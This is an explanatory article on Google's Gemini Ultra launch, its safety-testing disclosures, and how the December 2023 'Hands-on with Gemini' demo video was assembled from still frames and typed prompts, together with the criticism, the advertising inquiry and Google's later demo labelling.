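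Hsiao wrote that Google had completed the safety checks with external red teaming and the further tuning left unfinished in December, and she linked to an "updated" technical report for details. In the first report, *Gemini*, Google had promised these details "ahead of the general availability" of Ultra. Whether it kept that promise depends on what counts as general availability. Subscribers got the updated report on the same day as the model, while developers got the report first. In Google's *The next chapter of our Gemini era*, also from 8 February, Pichai told developers only that more details would follow the next week, and in the revised report Google still writes that the developer version of Ultra "will be available".

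It is hard to know exactly what the update contained that day. The first version of *Gemini* on arXiv, a public archive of research papers, dates from 19 December 2023 and the fourth from 17 June 2024. Google's web address for *Gemini* now leads to a text marked 2025, so readers need a web archive to find the December text. Google seems to have written the passage about developers around the time of the release, but it may have added or changed other passages later.

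Early opinions of Ultra were favourable. Hsiao reported that outside raters, who didn't know which chatbot had written each answer, preferred Gemini Advanced to its leading rivals, but she gave no figures. Zvi (2024), a blogger who had tried it before release, wrote in *AI #50* that the base model seemed better than GPT-4. Google's comparison with the free chatbot, which ran on Pro, showed a modest improvement. On a set of coding prompts, raters favoured Gemini Advanced by an average of 0.13 on a scale from −1.5 to 1.5.

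Gemini 1.5 Pro soon overtook Ultra as Google's best model. Outside testers were already trying a version of 1.5 Pro in February, the month Google released Ultra. By May, Google DeepMind's Oriol Vinyals was saying that the results put 1.5 Pro ahead of Ultra and showed the faster 1.5 Flash to be about equal to Ultra, in a post quoted in *The Gemini 1.5 Report*.

Later in February, Google stopped the chatbot from creating pictures of people after the chatbot had produced historically inaccurate ones. Google had added image creation the week before it released Ultra. Because a separate image model made the pictures, the episode is evidence about how well Google tested the product as a whole, but not about Ultra's text answers.

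### How later releases compare

Google tested Ultra first, then published the report and the model on the same day. But according to a timeline by PauseAI, which campaigns for a pause in AI development, Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro free for anyone to use on 25 March 2025 without publishing any information about safety testing. On 3 April, Google's head of product for Gemini told TechCrunch that there was no model card (a short document on a model's uses, limits and test results) because Google considered the release "experimental".

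A Google spokesperson said the company had tested 2.5 Pro internally before release, and a company can learn a lot from an experimental version. But calling a model experimental doesn't reduce the number of people who can use it. Ultra was also unfinished in December 2023, and Google limited access to people it selected.

In August 2025, 60 British lawmakers accused Google of breaking a promise it had made at an international AI summit in Seoul. Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust over delayed Gemini* (2025) reported that they also complained in their letter that the "minimal" model card Google eventually published had no real detail about external evaluations. Google DeepMind replied that it was meeting its commitments and that its models, including Gemini 2.5, underwent checks by the British institute, by then called the AI Security Institute, and by other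 outside testers. *60 U.K. lawmakers accuse Google of breaking AI safety pledge*, a forum post with extracts from a TIME article, adds that the institute did not have access to 2.5 Pro before its release. Both accounts can be true if the institute tested the model after its release.

Google has since been more open about who tests its models. Google DeepMind (2025) named Apollo Research, Vaultis and Dreadnode among the outside experts it works with to test models including Gemini 3. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) includes a question to the British government that refers to the institute's access to Gemini 3 before release. The minister declined to give ongoing updates on which models the institute was testing.

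Google let Ultra's outside testers turn off some filters to look for faults in the model. In autumn 2026, it again gave selected outsiders special access, this time providing Gemini 4 Argon without guardrails to vetted security defenders for use in their own work.

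## How the demonstration video was made and why it was criticised

Ultra was unavailable and Bard was limited to text, so most people first saw Gemini handle pictures in a video, "Hands-on with Gemini: Interacting with multimodal AI", which Google published on 6 December 2023. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, promoted it in a post that day, saying the best way to understand Gemini's abilities was to "see them in action", according to Tom's Hardware's *Google admits the Gemini AI demo hands-on video was staged*. TechCrunch reported that the video drew a million views in about a day.

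The video shows a person's hands at a table. The person talks, and Gemini's voice answers almost at once. The person draws a squiggle and turns it into a duck while Gemini comments on each stage and remarks that the colour is unrealistic. When the person brings out a blue toy duck, Gemini says "What the quack!" It then seems to follow a ball under moving cups, recognise shadow puppets and put sketches of planets in order. A viewer would naturally conclude that Gemini was watching through a camera and listening through a microphone.

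### From footage to conversation

To make the video, Google filmed a person's hands, then gave Gemini still frames from the footage with typed prompts. Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson was the first to report this, and Google confirmed it to the BBC (*Google admits AI viral video was edited to look better*). Google then shortened Gemini's written answers, cut the waiting time and added the voices. The magazine Assembly reported that the researchers had edited together successful responses, so viewers did not see the failures.

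Working from still images is easier than processing live video, because a model processing live video has to detect that something has happened and identify which moments matter. In the demonstration, a person had already done part of that work by choosing the frames.

Chen (2023), in *How it’s Made*, a post for developers from the same day, published some of the prompts. They differ from what viewers saw:

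| Scene | In the video | What the model received |
|---|---|---|
| Rock, paper, scissors | A hand silently makes gestures and Gemini names the game | One image of all three gestures, with a hint that it was a game |
| Planets | The person asks whether the order is correct | A similar question, plus an instruction to consider distance from the sun |
| Cups and ball | Gemini follows the ball as the cups move | Numbered positions, two worked swaps, then stills of a third swap |
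| Map | Gemini comes up with a guessing game | The idea for the game, its rules and an example turn |

Chen first showed Gemini the rock, paper and scissors gestures one at a time. It described the open hand correctly, took the fist for "a person knocking on a wooden door" and read the two fingers as the number two. It named the game only when Chen showed it all three gestures together and gave it a hint. Chen did not publish an attempt with all three gestures and no hint, so the hint may have been unnecessary.

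Gemini's answer is also longer in the video than in Chen's post. In the video it is "I know what you're doing! You're playing Rock, Paper, Scissors!", while the post has only the second sentence. Google had disclosed that it shortened answers, but that doesn't explain the extra sentence. Either the video's answer came from a different attempt or somebody added the first sentence.

In the planets scene, the person lays out sketches of the sun, Saturn and Earth. "Correct order" could equally mean order by size or by distance from the sun, and the typed prompt specified distance. The model still had to recognise the sketches and know that Earth is closer to the sun than Saturn is.

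In the cups-and-ball game, Chen numbered the cups 1 to 3 and told Gemini that the ball began under cup 3. The first worked example swapped cups 2 and 3, moving the ball to position 2, and the second swapped 1 and 2, moving it to position 1. Given stills of a new swap, Gemini identified the cups as 1 and 3 and correctly placed the ball in position 3.

A random guess would find the ball one time in three, so a single success isn't strong evidence. Chen acknowledged that Gemini sometimes failed, and that swapping two empty cups seemed to confuse it. The ball moved in both worked examples and in the test, so a model that had learned only that the ball always moves would pass the test but fail when two empty cups were swapped. One published run can't show whether Gemini was doing this, but the failures Chen described are consistent with it.

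In the video, the person puts down a world map and asks Gemini to think of a game. In Chen's post, a person described the game to Gemini, which would give a clue to a country for the player to point to. The prompt included a sample round about Greenland, with one wrong guess and one right one. Gemini then wrote a clue about kangaroos and koalas, and rejected the player's guess when they pointed to Brazil but accepted it when they pointed to Australia. The BBC called this impressive but said it was not the same as inventing the game.

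Google maintained that the voiceover came from real prompts, but the spoken request for a game idea doesn't appear in Chen's post. Google may have used a second prompt that it didn't publish, since Chen offered the post as a guide to only "some of the prompting approaches" behind the video.

Chen's post doesn't cover the duck drawing, which is the video's opening scene and perhaps the one where the model most appears to be watching live. Devin Coldewey of TechCrunch wrote that the omission made him doubt that scene too. Eli Collins, a vice president at Google DeepMind, told Bloomberg that the duck-drawing demonstration was still at the research stage and not part of Google's products, according to The Decoder's *Gemini co-lead Oriol Vinyals addresses criticism of Google Deepmind's staged multimodal demo* (2023).

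In the video, Gemini is unsure what a toy duck is made of until the person squeezes it and mentions the squeak. The BBC reported that Google had shown the model a still image of the duck and then typed that it squeaked when squeezed, so the model received no audio of the squeak.

### What Google disclosed, and where

Google disclosed some of this in several places. The most visible disclosure, which the law firm Kelley Drye quotes, was the line "Sequences shortened throughout" at the start of the video. A viewer who read it would expect cuts but still think the conversation had taken place.

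BGR noted that the opening text also described Google testing Gemini by "showing it a series of images". This was accurate, and a very attentive viewer might have taken it to mean still pictures. But the phrase was easy to miss in a video full of moving hands, and it did not indicate that a person had typed the questions.

Viewers had to click "more" below the video to read a note that "latency has been reduced and Gemini outputs have been shortened". The note accounted for the short delay (latency) before each reply but left out the still images and typed prompts. Only viewers who followed the link beside it to Chen's post could see the prompts, and Chen didn't name the model there.

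In a copy of the video's listing made in 2024, the title is *The capabilities of multimodal AI* (Google, 2023) and no longer includes the words "Hands-on". The link to Chen's post is labelled "Explore Gemini", which gives little indication that the post explains how Google made the video.

### The criticism and Google's replies

Coldewey wrote the harshest article, calling the video "pretty much faked", and he kept the word "faked" after a Google spokesperson asked him to change it. He wrote that nobody would have minded if Google had opened the video by calling it a stylised version of interactions its researchers had tested. Google instead titled it as a hands-on demonstration, and he asked how anyone could now trust the company's claims about what its models do. Some Google employees were also unhappy. The Decoder, citing Bloomberg and The Information, reported that one thought the video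 made it look unrealistically easy to get impressive results from Gemini.

A Google spokesperson replied that the video showed "real prompts and outputs from Gemini" and that Google had made it to inspire developers. Oriol Vinyals, who co-led Gemini, wrote that the prompts and outputs were real but shortened, and that the video illustrated what products built with Gemini "could look like". On 11 December, Sissie Hsiao, who ran Bard, said at a conference that the video "is completely real" and that Google had shortened parts for brevity (Robison 2023, *Google VP Sissie Hsiao*).

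The two sides were partly answering different questions.

As far as anyone outside Google can tell, the outputs were mostly real. Even Coldewey accepted that Gemini appeared to have generated the responses, and Vinyals posted a clip of himself getting similar answers from images and text in Google's developer tool. TheWrap's *Google's Gemini Marketing Trick* reported that short prompts in the clip worked as well as the long ones in Chen's post, which is a point in Google's favour.

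But Coldewey noticed that, before the planets question, the clip included instructions telling Gemini that it was an expert on planets and should consider the sequence of objects. The question had become shorter because some of the help was now in those instructions. For the duck drawing, the only evidence outsiders have is Google's own account.

The interaction did not take place as shown. Gemini received no speech or moving video, and it did not answer as quickly as the video suggested. Hsiao's phrase "completely real" is defensible only as a description of the prompts and answers. The video also left out the hints and worked examples given to Gemini, which made the model look more independent than it was.

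Google could have attempted an honest live demonstration of at least the simpler scenes, as a developer's recreation of the video showed. Tom's Guide's *YouTuber recreates 'faked' Google Gemini video* described how the developer, called Greg Technology, built an app that fed live camera images to GPT-4V, the version of OpenAI's model that accepts pictures. The app responded to hand gestures, a drawing of a duck and a game of rock, paper, scissors. He published the code, and the reporter got it running on a laptop within minutes, where it identified gestures, a coffee cup and a book. Tom's Guide concluded that OpenAI was far ahead, but that doesn't follow, because nobody had tried Gemini in the same app.

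The two most important facts about the video, its use of still frames and typed prompts, were clear only in a separate post behind a link that most viewers would never open. This makes it hard to accept Google's statement to TechCrunch that it had been "upfront and transparent" about the edits. Grady Booch, a senior engineer at IBM, replied to Vinyals that Google "should have made this abundantly clear".

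### The advertising inquiry

The National Advertising Division, a body through which the US advertising industry regulates itself, later opened an inquiry into the video as part of its routine monitoring. The division examined whether the video accurately showed how Gemini responded to voice and video prompts, and how fast, according to *Following National Advertising Division Inquiry, Google Voluntarily Unlists Video Demonstrating Google Gemini*, published on 12 September 2024 by its parent organisation, BBB National Programs.

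Google agreed to unlist the video, which removed it from search results, and not to post it on other channels. The Division then closed the case without ruling on the merits or finding that the video misled anyone. Under its procedures, it treats the claims, for compliance purposes, as if it had recommended that Google discontinue them.

People could still watch the video alongside Chen's post, and Kelley Drye reported that the Division was not concerned that the two together would mislead consumers. This supports the critics' main complaint, since the same footage became acceptable once it appeared with an explanation. The remedy came late, nine months after the launch.

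### How Google labelled later demonstrations

Google had changed its labels by 15 February 2024, when it introduced Gemini 1.5 Pro. Google (2024) put "Video sped up for demo purposes" in the caption of each clip, where readers could see it without clicking. The listing for one clip, Google's *Problem solving across 100,633 lines of code* (2024), names the model and describes the film as a recording of a "single continuous interaction". It also gives the size of the input in tokens, the small units into which a model divides text and images. The code file and one image took up 816,767 of the 818,495 tokens, leaving about 1,700 for the typed text.

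In May 2024 Google showed Project Astra, a prototype assistant that does what Gemini had only appeared to do in December. In the video, a person walks around with a phone, asks questions aloud and gets spoken answers about what the camera sees. Google's post, reproduced by MobileSyrup, said the video had two parts, each "captured in a single take, in real time". Google DeepMind's *Project Astra* page lists the devices as a Pixel phone and a prototype pair of glasses.

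These labels address the main objections to the December video almost point by point. But Gizmodo Australia (2024) pointed out that the Astra demonstration was still recorded, while OpenAI had shown similar abilities in GPT-4o live on stage the day before.

Google began releasing live camera conversation to the public in March 2025, about 15 months after the December video, as part of Gemini Live, the spoken mode of its chatbot. Google's *5 ways to use Gemini Live with camera and screen sharing*, from 7 April, announced the feature's extension to Pixel 9 and Galaxy S25 phones. In May, Google's *Gemini gets more personal, proactive and powerful* announced that it was free for everyone on Android and iOS. Google (2025) described the feature as Project Astra's camera abilities brought into a product. The December video therefore showed fairly well where Google was heading, though it was a poor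 guide to what Gemini could do at the time.

### Judging a recorded demonstration

Google didn't specify in the December video whether it showed Pro or Ultra, which viewers needed to know to judge it. The video also had a chapter on generating images together with text, which Chen wrote would not be ready in the first version of Gemini that people could try.

The reader also needs the full inputs, including any instructions given before filming starts, because a short question can follow a long set-up, as with the planets question.

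The number of attempts matters just as much, and companies rarely give it. If a model succeeds at a task three times in ten, someone who records ten attempts has a 97% chance of getting at least one success to show:

1 − 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.97

Editing also affects how strongly a video supports claims about a model's abilities. A model with an 80% chance of success at each of five tasks will get through all five in a row only about 33% of the time (0.8⁵), but an editor who films each task separately can easily put together five successes. A continuous take like Astra's is therefore much better evidence than the December video, although viewers don't know how many takes Google DeepMind recorded.

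The best way to check the demonstration is for outsiders to repeat it. Timothy Lee of Understanding AI wanted to try Gemini's image abilities in launch week but couldn't in Bard. A week later developers could send pictures to Gemini Pro Vision, but a failure there would have proved little about the video, which might have used Ultra. Today anyone with a suitable phone can shuffle three cups in front of Gemini Live and count how often it finds the ball, though they will be testing a newer model.
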